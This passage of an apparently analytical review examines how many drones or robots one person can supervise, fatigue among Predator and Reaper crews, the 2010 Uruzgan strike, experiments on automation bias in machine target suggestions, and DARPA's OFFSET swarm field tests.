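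Teams collected more objects as they grew to six robots, with little or no gain beyond that. The number of robots lost rose sharply between four and six. Crandall and Cummings therefore put the real capacity at four to six robots, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. They then checked whether the formulas could have predicted this from sessions with only one team size.

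The basic formula predicted a different capacity for each team size. The prediction was low when based on measurements from two-robot teams, and it rose almost linearly as the team grew. This happened because neglect time changed with the operator's behaviour. People with two robots had time to step in before a robot needed help, and often did, while people with eight left each robot alone until it reached its goal. Interaction time differed by only about two seconds between the smallest and largest teams.

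The version with wait times gave steadier predictions across team sizes, but they were too low. The formula would err in this direction if it counted queues twice, although Crandall and Cummings do not give that explanation. A more elaborate method from Crandall's 2005 work, which also used the robots' performance, predicted three robots from most team sizes and five from one. None of the methods reliably predicted the observed range of four to six.

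In the maze, the researchers estimated that operators became worse at picking which robot to help next as the number of robots increased, an effect that none of these formulas measures directly. With armed drones, the equivalent mistake would be to spend a minute on a routine route change while another drone waits for someone to look at a doubtful target.

Another MIT study tried to link operator capacity to mission results instead of time. It added up penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays in a simulated mission, and predicted that performance would be best with two to four armed drones and fall significantly beyond about five. Porat and colleagues found that experienced operators could control the missions and sensors of no more than three drones, which is within the two-to-four range. The agreement is encouraging, but the tasks were different, and the best number in the MIT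 model would change with the penalty assigned to a missed target.

### Recent criticism of fan-out

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) return to the weakness that the maze exposed. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, they argue that neglect time mixes up how long the robot can manage alone with how long the operator thinks it can. Suppose a drone can fly safely for eight minutes. An operator who believes the figure is four will check it twice as often as necessary and have less time for other drones. An operator who believes it is 12 will leave it in trouble for four minutes. In both cases, the operator handles fewer drones well than the drone's abilities would allow.

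Their model therefore separates potential fan-out, which is set by the robot's abilities, from the actual fan-out a particular person achieves. The further the operator's estimate is from the truth, the further actual fan-out falls below potential fan-out. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested the new model again in a different setting and also found it more accurate than two older ones.

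By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulations of robots surveying an area, and found that the largest workable team was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. Real interaction and neglect times vary around their averages, and a good rule for choosing which robot to help next can let the operator supervise more robots. These results show what a schedule makes possible, whereas Perkins and colleagues measured what people did. For armed drones, the measurements of people deserve more weight, since an efficient schedule is no use to an operator who hasn't noticed that a drone needs help.

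Designers still use the simpler formulas. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising fleets of inspection drones, used one to choose how many drones its participants would control. It divided the average time between interactions, about 263 seconds, by the average length of an interaction, including a few seconds for operators to get their bearings. This is a sensible way to pick a starting point for a laboratory study, but it would be a poor way to decide how many armed drones to give one person, because the formula has no term for drones that wait in a queue or go unnoticed.

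One way around the limit is to give orders to groups of drones instead of to each drone, as operators do in field tests with a hundred or more robots. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes that very large teams need this kind of control, but that it gives the operator a poorer view of each robot and less ability to direct it. That may be acceptable for a survey or a search, but an operator who has to approve a strike needs a close view of one drone's target, and group control makes that harder to get.

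## Fatigue, boredom and information overload in Predator and Reaper crews

Armed American drones have usually had far more staff than is assumed in the fan-out formulas. A whole crew handles one aircraft, and analysts elsewhere watch its video. Having enough people did not guarantee good judgement. Military researchers found the crews chronically tired, and in February 2010 one crew helped bring about a strike on Afghan civilians after analysts had reported children among them.

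### Who watches the video

The pilot and sensor operator of a Predator or its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, work with a mission intelligence coordinator, who exchanges messages with analysts elsewhere. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes all three entering the control station together. The station can be in Nevada while the aircraft circles over Afghanistan.

HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, an extract from a book on drone warfare, describes a team of six in Florida following one Predator's video in 2010. One analyst watched the screen while another typed what it seemed to show. Two "screeners" sent these conclusions to the coordinator in Nevada by chat message. A fifth person supervised, and a sixth supplied geographical information.

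Some analysts had to follow much more than one aircraft. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) describes a 25-year-old lieutenant at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia who worked 12-hour days in front of ten overhead screens. He had as many as 30 chats open and the pilot of a U-2 spy plane talking in his ear. Even when each aircraft has its own crew, the people who interpret its video may be dividing their attention.

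### Shifts and sleep

A Predator can stay in the air for longer than a crew can concentrate, so crews relieve each other around the clock. A 2005 Pentagon planning document presented this as an advantage, stating that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance". *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) quotes that line and reports the effects of shift work on one squadron.

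The squadron, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, flew missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. A survey in 2005 had found its crews more fatigued and closer to burnout than the crews of AWACS radar planes, who were also in heavy demand. At the time, the pilots changed between day, evening and night shifts every week. The squadron then switched to a monthly rotation, with six days on and three days off, which should have given people more time to adjust and recover. A survey of 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators in December 2006 found no improvement.

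Nearly half of the crew members surveyed scored above 10 on the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, which runs to 24 and asks how likely people are to doze off in everyday situations such as watching television. Scores above 10 are a concern for performance at work. The researchers also asked how likely crew members were to doze off in the control station during a very boring period. About 23 per cent reported a moderate chance, and another 18 per cent a high chance. Only a quarter said they would never doze there.

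The volunteers rated their own chance of dozing, so the figures do not show how many people fell asleep at the controls, and the added question had not been validated. But the answers were consistent with the rest of the data, as people who reported a moderate or high chance of dozing in the control station had about five times the odds of scoring above 10 on the established scale.

There is less evidence on whether tired drone crews make worse decisions about targets. Tvaryanas and colleagues cite a small study in which Army drone crews detected and recognised targets less well at night and reacted more slowly. They also cite a field study in which Air Force crews' alertness and flying deteriorated over a single shift.

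### Too few crews or too dull a job

The Nellis squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, but the responsible Air Force command required 12. Tvaryanas and colleagues simulated four shift patterns over 180 days, and none did better than the existing one. With so few crews, the squadron could not add days off. The researchers concluded that the root problem was this shortage of people, not the shift pattern.

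The work itself may also have contributed to fatigue. Pilots scored higher than sensor operators on one scale of mental fatigue, and the researchers suspected the strain of staying alert for hours while little happened. The other fatigue scales showed no such difference, so the evidence is weak.

In a larger survey between 2009 and 2011, the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine questioned more than 800 drone operators. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, as did 41 per cent of sensor operators and 39 per cent of intelligence coordinators. So did 44 per cent of pilots and 48 per cent of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons. Firing missiles is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the stress.

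The researchers identified four problems: long hours, frequent shift changes, low staffing and the "mind numbing" task of sustained vigilance. Recruiting more crews would help with the first three. Even a fully staffed squadron would still need people to keep watch, although each person could take shorter turns at the screen.

*Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper "drone" operators* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) extended this work to 1,094 operators, from eighteen squadrons according to HuffPost. It used the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which measures exhaustion, cynicism and people's sense of doing their job well. When a strike is up for approval, an exhausted operator may miss a child on the screen, while a cynical one may see the child and not bother to argue. All of these surveys are more than a decade old, and staffing may have changed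 since.

### One pilot and four Predators

A shortage of crews makes it tempting to give each pilot more aircraft, and the Air Force was already trying this when Tvaryanas and colleagues did their surveys. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes tests over southern Nevada in September 2005, in which one pilot controlled two Predators and then four from a new multi-aircraft control station. The system flew its first mission over Iraq in March 2006.

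According to Nellis Air Force Base's *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, one pilot could actively engage a target with one Predator while three others stayed near stationary targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people at the controls instead of eight.

The arrangement relied on three of the four aircraft seeing little activity. If two convoys started moving at once, each sensor operator could keep a camera on one of them, but a single pilot would have to fly both aircraft and decide about both targets.

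The new station did not change the Air Force's normal practice. In May 2009, its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said that one crew still flew one Predator and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants* (2009). Ten years later, a director at the manufacturer, General Atomics, told Janes that the multi-aircraft system "was not adopted".

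The company's next version had a narrower purpose, which was to let one pilot control several Reapers in transit or on routine surveillance. If one received a strike mission, the pilot would hand it over to a separate control station with its own crew, according to UAS Vision. This suggests that the company thought sharing a pilot was impractical during strikes, but it does not prove that the Air Force rejected the older system for that reason. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Demonstrates A2E Concept with AFSOC* (2024) reports that a single crew controlled three Reapers in a December 2023 demonstration with Air Force Special Operations Command.

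Handing over an aircraft solves the workload problem, but it can leave the people deciding on a strike with less knowledge than the previous crew had. For example, if two children entered a house in the morning and the new crew took over later, that crew may not know the children are there unless the first pilot noticed them and passed this on.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

The handover plan also assumes that someone supervising several aircraft during a quiet period will notice when one needs attention. Hart (2010) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, working in the MIT group that had run the four-drone experiment. Thirty people aged 19 to 32 provided complete data, and 43 per cent of them had military experience. Each spent four hours supervising four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked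 them and destroyed hostile ones.

Hart made the mission dull on purpose. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Software planned the routes and prompted the operator to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room, with snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access. They received $125, and the best performer would win a $250 gift card.

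The mission required participants' input for an average of 1.87 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They made extra work for themselves and were busy for 11.4 per cent of the time, whichever interval they had. The extra work helped them find and destroy targets but interfered with the software's tracking of targets it had already found.

Hart used video recordings to classify what participants were doing. On average, they spent 34 per cent of the time focused on the display, 22 per cent looking at it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44 per cent not paying attention to it. Focused attention declined until the third hour and then levelled off.

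The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience, who focused on the display for 75 per cent of the session. The runner-up, a 28-year-old man with military experience, was distracted for 37 per cent of it, mostly by a long political argument with another participant. During the argument, he still looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. The other participant looked away whenever he did, but she turned to a project on her laptop and did not finish in the top eight.

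The published version, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), reports that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* went further, reporting that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment cannot show that, because Hart did not compare people who had distractions with people who had none. Participants who focused more also tended to score higher, though the relationship was only marginally significant. A safer conclusion is that some people can do well despite distraction if they check the display often enough.

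The spread of results is more worrying for anyone planning to staff an armed drone this way. More than a third of participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five of the 30 destroyed neither in four hours. In a later experiment, reported in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Cummings (2013) found that periodic alerts could help operators who were distracted for long periods but might not suit those who could stay focused.

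Checking every minute and a half worked for the runner-up because the simulation prompted him when he had to make a decision, and a colour code showed which targets were hostile. Checking that infrequently would work less well for judging whether a real strike is safe. A child can walk into a house in ten seconds, between two checks. When the software later suggests the house as a target, the operator will respond promptly but will not know that the child is inside.

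### The convoy in Uruzgan

The strike in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 followed hours of close observation. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, condensed from David Cloud's reconstruction for the Los Angeles Times, describes the events minute by minute. A dozen US special operations soldiers had landed near the village of Khod during the night to look for insurgents. At about 5 a.m., the crew of an American gunship saw two vehicles meet a few miles to the north and flash their headlights. A third vehicle joined them later. The passengers were shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical treatment and families visiting relatives.

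The soldiers' captain was responsible for ordering any airstrike, and he first had to establish that the people in the convoy were armed and posed an imminent threat. He could not see the convoy, so he relied on the Predator crew in Nevada, who watched the video themselves and passed on what the screeners in Florida reported.

| Time | Report or decision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5:14 | The captain's unit radios that he intends to destroy the vehicles and the people in them | The Predator crew looks for weapons |
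| 5:15 | The pilot thinks he sees a rifle | The camera operator says it may be "just a warm spot" |
| 5:30 | The pilot and camera operator both think a man has a rifle | The captain's unit asks for more information |
| 5:37 | A screener reports one or more children | The crew doubts it; the pilot radios "a possible rifle and two possible children" |
| 7:38 | The pilot reports 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children | Asked about the children's ages, the camera operator says they look more like adolescents or teenagers |
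| 7:40 | The captain's unit says he has identified the convoy as hostile | The pilot agrees, and adds that a screener now reports only one teenager |
| 8:43 | Army commanders order two helicopters into position to attack | The convoy has turned away from Khod, but the crew assumes it is circling round the soldiers |

Shortly before 9 a.m., the captain ordered the strike. The convoy was by then about 12 miles from his soldiers. The helicopters' missiles hit the first and third vehicles, and the Predator was to attack anyone who fled. At 9:15, the crew saw survivors in brightly coloured clothes waving at the helicopters, and the intelligence coordinator identified them as women and children.

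An early American count put the dead at 15 or 16 men. Village elders said 23 people had died, including boys aged three and four. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted higher command posts for failing to give the captain the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. No one in the operation faced a court martial.

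### Overload or eagerness

Nearly a year later, military officials gave Shanker and Richtel another explanation: information overload. The crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and the officials said it did not focus enough on the reports of children. One senior officer, speaking anonymously, said the deaths would have been prevented "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

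The crew was busy, but the recorded conversation fits this explanation poorly. They noticed the first report of children as soon as it arrived, and disputed it. The camera operator said he didn't think there would be children out at that hour and demanded a still image. The pilot asked, "Why are they so quick to call kids but not to call a rifle?" At 6:22, as the men climbed back into the vehicles after praying, the camera operator called them a "sweet target".

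Overload alone should make people miss messages of every kind, including reports of weapons. This crew's mistakes mostly made the convoy look more hostile. They treated a possible rifle as evidence of an attack but wanted proof that a possible child was a child. They even interpreted the convoy's turn away from the soldiers as a sign of an attack from the side. Eagerness to strike, or at least a firm belief that these were insurgents, explains this pattern better than overload does.

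But people outside the crew also contributed to that belief. Six minutes after the headlights flashed, before anyone had reported a weapon, the captain's unit announced that he intended to destroy the convoy. Intercepted phone calls suggested that a Taliban unit was gathering nearby, and insurgents had killed a special operations soldier in the district a year earlier. One screener also revised the report of children downwards. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which draws on the investigation file, describes how the crew and the soldiers' air controller strengthened each other's suspicions as they talked. The U.S. Air Force's *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) likewise blames communication, experience and decisions on the ground and in the air.

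Overload probably made this shared belief harder to correct, since a crew handling dozens of messages has little time to recheck its first impression. Fatigue may also have contributed, but the findings published by U.S. Forces Afghanistan do not mention it. The Patriot crew decided in seconds, but here almost four hours passed between the first sighting and the strike, and McHale credited the captain with patience.

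The two explanations call for different remedies. If overload was the main problem, more staff and fewer chats should help. The Florida unit's commander "doubled up every position" that morning, according to Geographical Imaginations, but the extra analysts saw the same narrow picture, and their conclusions still reached the captain through a crew that had already made up its mind. If the main problem was a shared belief, someone who doubts it needs a direct way to reach the person giving the order.

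No software had suggested the convoy as a target. In a system that only suggests targets, a label such as "armed group" could give everyone the same first impression at once, and a screener who saw a child would have to dispute the label as well as the crew's judgment.

The Air Force began installing equipment that let video analysts speak directly to drone pilots. According to PBS, the analysts in Indiana following another Predator mission in 2011 did not yet have this equipment when the drone killed two American servicemen by mistake.

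## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine's target judgement

The Uruzgan strike cannot show how often people reject a machine's wrong suggestion, because no software had labelled the convoy. Several research teams have measured this by giving people advice about targets, some of it wrong, and counting how often they followed the wrong advice. They did so from less than a tenth to two-thirds of the time, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether they could check the advice for themselves.

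Cummings saw early signs of possible automation bias in tests of a rough prototype of a decision aid for redirecting Tactical Tomahawk missiles. More automation did not necessarily improve performance. But the aid helped people decide which missile to send, so its errors would have been poor allocations of missiles, whereas a suggestion-only drone can misidentify the target.

### Navy operators who accept or reject suggestions

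The experiment closest to a suggestion-only design comes from undersea warfare. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty American military personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Software drew a dashed circle around each possible target, and the participants clicked "Accept" or "Reject". Some of the circles were false alarms, at a rate that matched that of equipment in service. The researchers keep this rate secret.

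Each person stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four searches, the last at 7 a.m. on the second day. They accepted 27 per cent of the false suggestions when rested, 21 per cent after midnight and 23 per cent the next morning, so fatigue did not make them more likely to accept false suggestions. They also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, whether rested or tired.

The software did not help much. Rested participants found about 79 per cent of the main targets with or without it. Nobody searched without it at night. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice explain the steady results better than the software does.

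Fatigue made people worse at judging their own answers. By the last session, they were more confident in their false detections (2.5 on a five-point scale, up from 2.1) but no more confident in their correct ones. The Navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to investigate a threat. A commander who asks a tired drone operator how sure they are may likewise get a less useful answer. The participants' trust in the software also fell, but they kept accepting its suggestions at about the same rate, so operators' stated trust in a system is a poor measure of how much they rely on it.

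### Cadets, the public and enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a suggestion that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

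Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes changes from wrong to right, so it does not measure automation bias. Participants had answered only 53 per cent of the practice rounds correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. These rates are adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Neither rate counts people who started with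 a wrong answer and kept it when the AI gave the same one.

The cadets are future officers, not drone operators, and they took the test as a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. The public took it in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots became common. Still, the gap between the two groups is large enough to make the public a doubtful stand-in for the military.

### A robot that gave random advice

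*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in a game about drone warfare. The researchers tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. They first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the game seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

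The robot disagreed with half of the participants' answers, regardless of whether those answers were correct. When it disagreed, students changed their answer 58 per cent of the time and online participants 67 per cent. Changing answers lowered accuracy in these cases from 72 to 54 per cent among students and from 65 to 41 per cent among online participants.

It is less clear that the participants were foolish to listen to the robot. They never learned which answers were right, and most felt unsure. Someone who is guessing will disagree with even a perfect machine half the time, so the disagreements alone did not prove that the robot was useless. But they had no evidence that it was accurate, either. It had said that it could process such images and could make mistakes. Online participants nevertheless rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

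A talking humanoid robot changed participants' minds slightly more often than a machine that showed its opinion in a text box (68 per cent against 65), but the text box is closer to what a drone operator would see. Participants were less willing to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". If this holds outside the laboratory, operators would be more likely to accept a wrong suggestion to hold fire than a wrong suggestion to strike.

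Players of the game had to rely on memory because the symbols had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, but a drone operator can usually look at the target again. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

| Participants | What they could check | How often they went along |
|---|---|---|
| 36 trained military personnel | The sonar image, with tools to zoom and measure | Accepted 21–27% of false suggestions |
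| 236 West Point cadets | The aircraft's features, against a guide | Switched in about 8% of easier rounds with wrong advice |
| 702 young members of the public | The same | Switched in about 18% of those rounds |
| 135 students | Only their memory | Switched in 58% of cases when a random opinion contradicted them |
| 423 online adults | Only their memory | Switched in 67% of those cases |

The percentages measure slightly different things, and the groups differed in other ways besides what they could check. But the gap between the last two rows and the rest is wide, and it makes sense that people rely more on a machine's advice when they cannot check it.

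### When people reject good advice

Researchers call the opposite error "algorithm aversion". Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent, and conclude that both groups made this error much more often than they followed wrong advice. The figures are probably too high. The cadet analysis covers 516 rounds, which is about how many easier rounds with AI advice the design would have given them in total, whether or not the AI disagreed with them. Roughly half of that advice was correct, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost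 nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer.

The Navy experiment gives a more reliable figure because participants had to click "Reject" to turn down a suggestion. They rejected about one correct suggestion in five. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they lacked confidence in the AI.

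People may also trust a machine on some questions and not others. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, reports that participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement, and none described following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. People's written explanations are weak evidence of what swayed them. Even so, an operator could refuse to let a machine decide whether a strike is right and still accept its identification of an object on the screen as a rocket launcher.

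A drone operator who rejects a correct suggestion may let a launcher escape and fire on someone later, while one who approves a wrong suggestion may kill a family at once. An air force that trains operators to reject fewer correct suggestions therefore needs to check that they don't also start approving more wrong ones.

### How 95 suggestions can include 50 mistakes

The number of mistakes that reach an operator depends on both how good the software is and how rare real targets are. Suppose software scans 50 real targets and 1,000 other objects. It flags 45 of the targets (90 per cent) and 50 of the other objects (5 per cent). The operator receives 95 suggestions, more than half of them wrong, even though the software sorted almost 95 per cent of the objects correctly.

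Suppose a fresh reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the wrong suggestions and an overloaded one rejects 30 per cent. To keep the example simple, both approve every correct suggestion.

| | Fresh reviewer | Overloaded reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions approved | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong suggestions approved | 10 | 35 |
| Share of approved strikes that are wrong | 18% | 44% |

A commander who counted only the real targets destroyed would judge both reviewers equally good. Neither reviewer could do anything about the five targets the software missed.

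Real reviewers also reject some correct suggestions. At the rates from the Navy experiment's last session, a reviewer would approve about 12 of the 50 wrong suggestions and reject about 9 of the 45 correct ones.

The 30 per cent figure for the overloaded reviewer is invented, and the evidence that time pressure makes people defer to a machine is mixed. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues studied people who planned strikes by matching missiles to missions with a computer's help (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

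A larger share of the same software's suggestions would be wrong in a place with fewer targets. With only ten targets among the 1,000 other objects, the share would be about 85 per cent.

Better software can help more than a better reviewer. Software that flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless objects would make ten wrong suggestions, and even the overloaded reviewer would approve only seven of them. Some of this gain may be lost because people check less when a machine is rarely wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who stopped checking would approve all ten, as many as the fresh reviewer approved with the worse software.

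### Why a second look at the same image adds little

The 80 per cent in this example depends on what the reviewer can see. The 50 wrong suggestions are the harmless objects that the software rated most like targets. They might be lorries carrying pipes that resemble launch tubes on a thermal camera. If the reviewer sees only the same thermal image, cropped to the lorry, the pipes are likely to look like launch tubes to the reviewer too.

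Suppose the software and the reviewer, each working alone, would mistake 5 per cent of the 1,000 harmless objects for targets. If they make mistakes for unrelated reasons, the reviewer will approve about 5 per cent of the software's 50 mistakes, which is two or three objects. If the same features fool both, the reviewer may approve all 50. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone does not determine how many of the software's mistakes the approval step removes.

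People do not seem to allow for this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated an AI's predictions and their own information as if they were statistically independent. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but contextual information, which the AI may lack, did.

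For a drone operator, such information might be a second camera angle, footage from an hour earlier, or a report from someone on the ground that the lorry belongs to a plumber. Without it, agreement with the software can create false confidence. In Holbrook's experiments, people who kept their answer after the robot agreed with them became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, though the robot's agreement was random. An operator who looks at the software's image and sees what the software reported may treat this as independent confirmation, even though both judgements rely on the same picture. A similar problem arose when Patriot batteries reported the same false missile track over Iraq.

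A reviewer who sees the same image as the machine can still contribute local knowledge. An operator who has watched the district for months may know that lorries carry pipes to a building site every morning. That knowledge is most useful when the screen shows the road, the building site and the time of day. If the screen shows only the lorry and a label, the operator cannot apply most of it.

### Training, stated reliability and deciding first

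The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but they can't show that it was the cause, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The Navy participants had trained for their actual job and still accepted more than a fifth of the false suggestions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots. The content of the training matters too, since the US Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system.

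Knowing a little about AI may make people too ready to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare the pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. But these figures include changes to the right answer, and their statistical model predicted very little about who would switch. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI had no significant effect on following wrong advice.

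Telling people how reliable a system is influences their decisions. In the aircraft experiments, cadets were told that some advisers had been extensively tested and that others were still being tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for the first kind and 4.6 per cent for the second, whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust, but both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the descriptions did not help cadets find the right answer. In war, such descriptions would help only if the tests resembled the battlefield. Software that passed its tests on desert vehicles, for example, may be much less reliable in a town.

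Smith and colleagues propose showing the machine's confidence in each suggestion, which might be more useful. But participants in the fact-checking experiment made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best policy there was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and leave the uncertain ones to people. That may suit fact-checking, where someone can correct a mistake later. For strikes, the same policy would remove human approval from every target the software identified with high confidence, including any it got wrong.

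Another idea is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's. Participants in Holbrook's experiments and in the aircraft experiments had to do this, and most of those in Holbrook's still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. No group in these experiments saw the advice first, so the results can't show whether committing to an answer helped. Students who did not defer to the robot had been more confident in their first answer (66 out of 100, against 49 for those who did), which suggests that a first view is more useful when it rests on a good look at the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals, but they did not test the measures on target judgements.

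Deciding before seeing the software's judgement is difficult with a suggestion-only drone, because the software chooses what the operator looks at. A designer could avoid this by showing objects without labels and mixing in some that the software had not flagged, so that appearing on the screen no longer implied that an object was a target. At two minutes an object, reviewing the 95 suggestions in the example already takes more than three hours, and adding the same number of unflagged objects would double that.

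## Field tests of one person supervising a hundred robots

The reviewers in the 95-suggestion example only judged suggestions. A drone operator also has to direct the aircraft, and laboratory studies have mostly found that one person can direct between two and a dozen. The strongest evidence for a much higher number comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person directed swarms of small drones and ground robots through mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the commanders' workload at the last of six field exercises, in November 2021, and concluded that the answer is yes.

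### Choosing tactics instead of steering robots

A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built the swarm from commercial machines that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, with an icon for each vehicle. The commander worked in a building at the training site, usually standing, and could not see the real vehicles.

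The commander gave orders as "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building, cordoning off an area or exploring a building's rooms. If the commander pointed at a building and chose "surveil", software called the dispatcher could find nearby drones with the right cameras and assign them the job. Each drone then planned its own route and flew home when finished. If its battery ran low, another drone could take its place. The commander could also pick vehicles one by one, but usually didn't need to.

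The team made many of the decisions before a shift began. It wrote a mission plan, tested it in simulation and divided it into stages, which the commander started with a signal. In the early stages the robots gathered information about the town, and in later ones they located and secured a "high-value target".

In one OFFSET shift, a single order was meant to occupy close to sixty vehicles. The commander's work depended more on the number of orders and how often something went wrong than on the number of robots. This explains much of the difference from the fan-out studies, in which the operator attends to each vehicle in turn.

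The commander also had help from colleagues, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and looked after the dispatcher. One walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that the simulated enemy had knocked out. Another told the commander which plans and tactics to use. One person gave the swarm its orders, but an air force that planned for one operator per hundred drones would also have to count the team that kept the swarm running.

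### Half an hour of overload in 17 hours

Both commanders had been on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. They wore sensors during 12 shifts, and every five seconds an algorithm estimated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. It classified 377 of 12,181 readings as overload, which is about 3.1 per cent, or 31 minutes. The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because the calculation left the overload readings out of the total. Adams and colleagues count 22.5 hours of data, but 12,181 readings at five-second intervals cover only about 17 hours.

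Because of rain, the commanders worked four of the 12 shifts in a hotel conference room, where they directed only simulated vehicles. Excluding those shifts makes little difference to the overload rate, which is then 2.9 per cent (300 of 10,211 readings).

The figure of a hundred robots also includes simulated vehicles, and not all the vehicles were active at once. On 16 November, one commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all. The simulated enemy knocked out many of them soon after launch, so the number active was at times much lower. Even so, the swarm was many times larger than the group of four drones in the MIT experiment.

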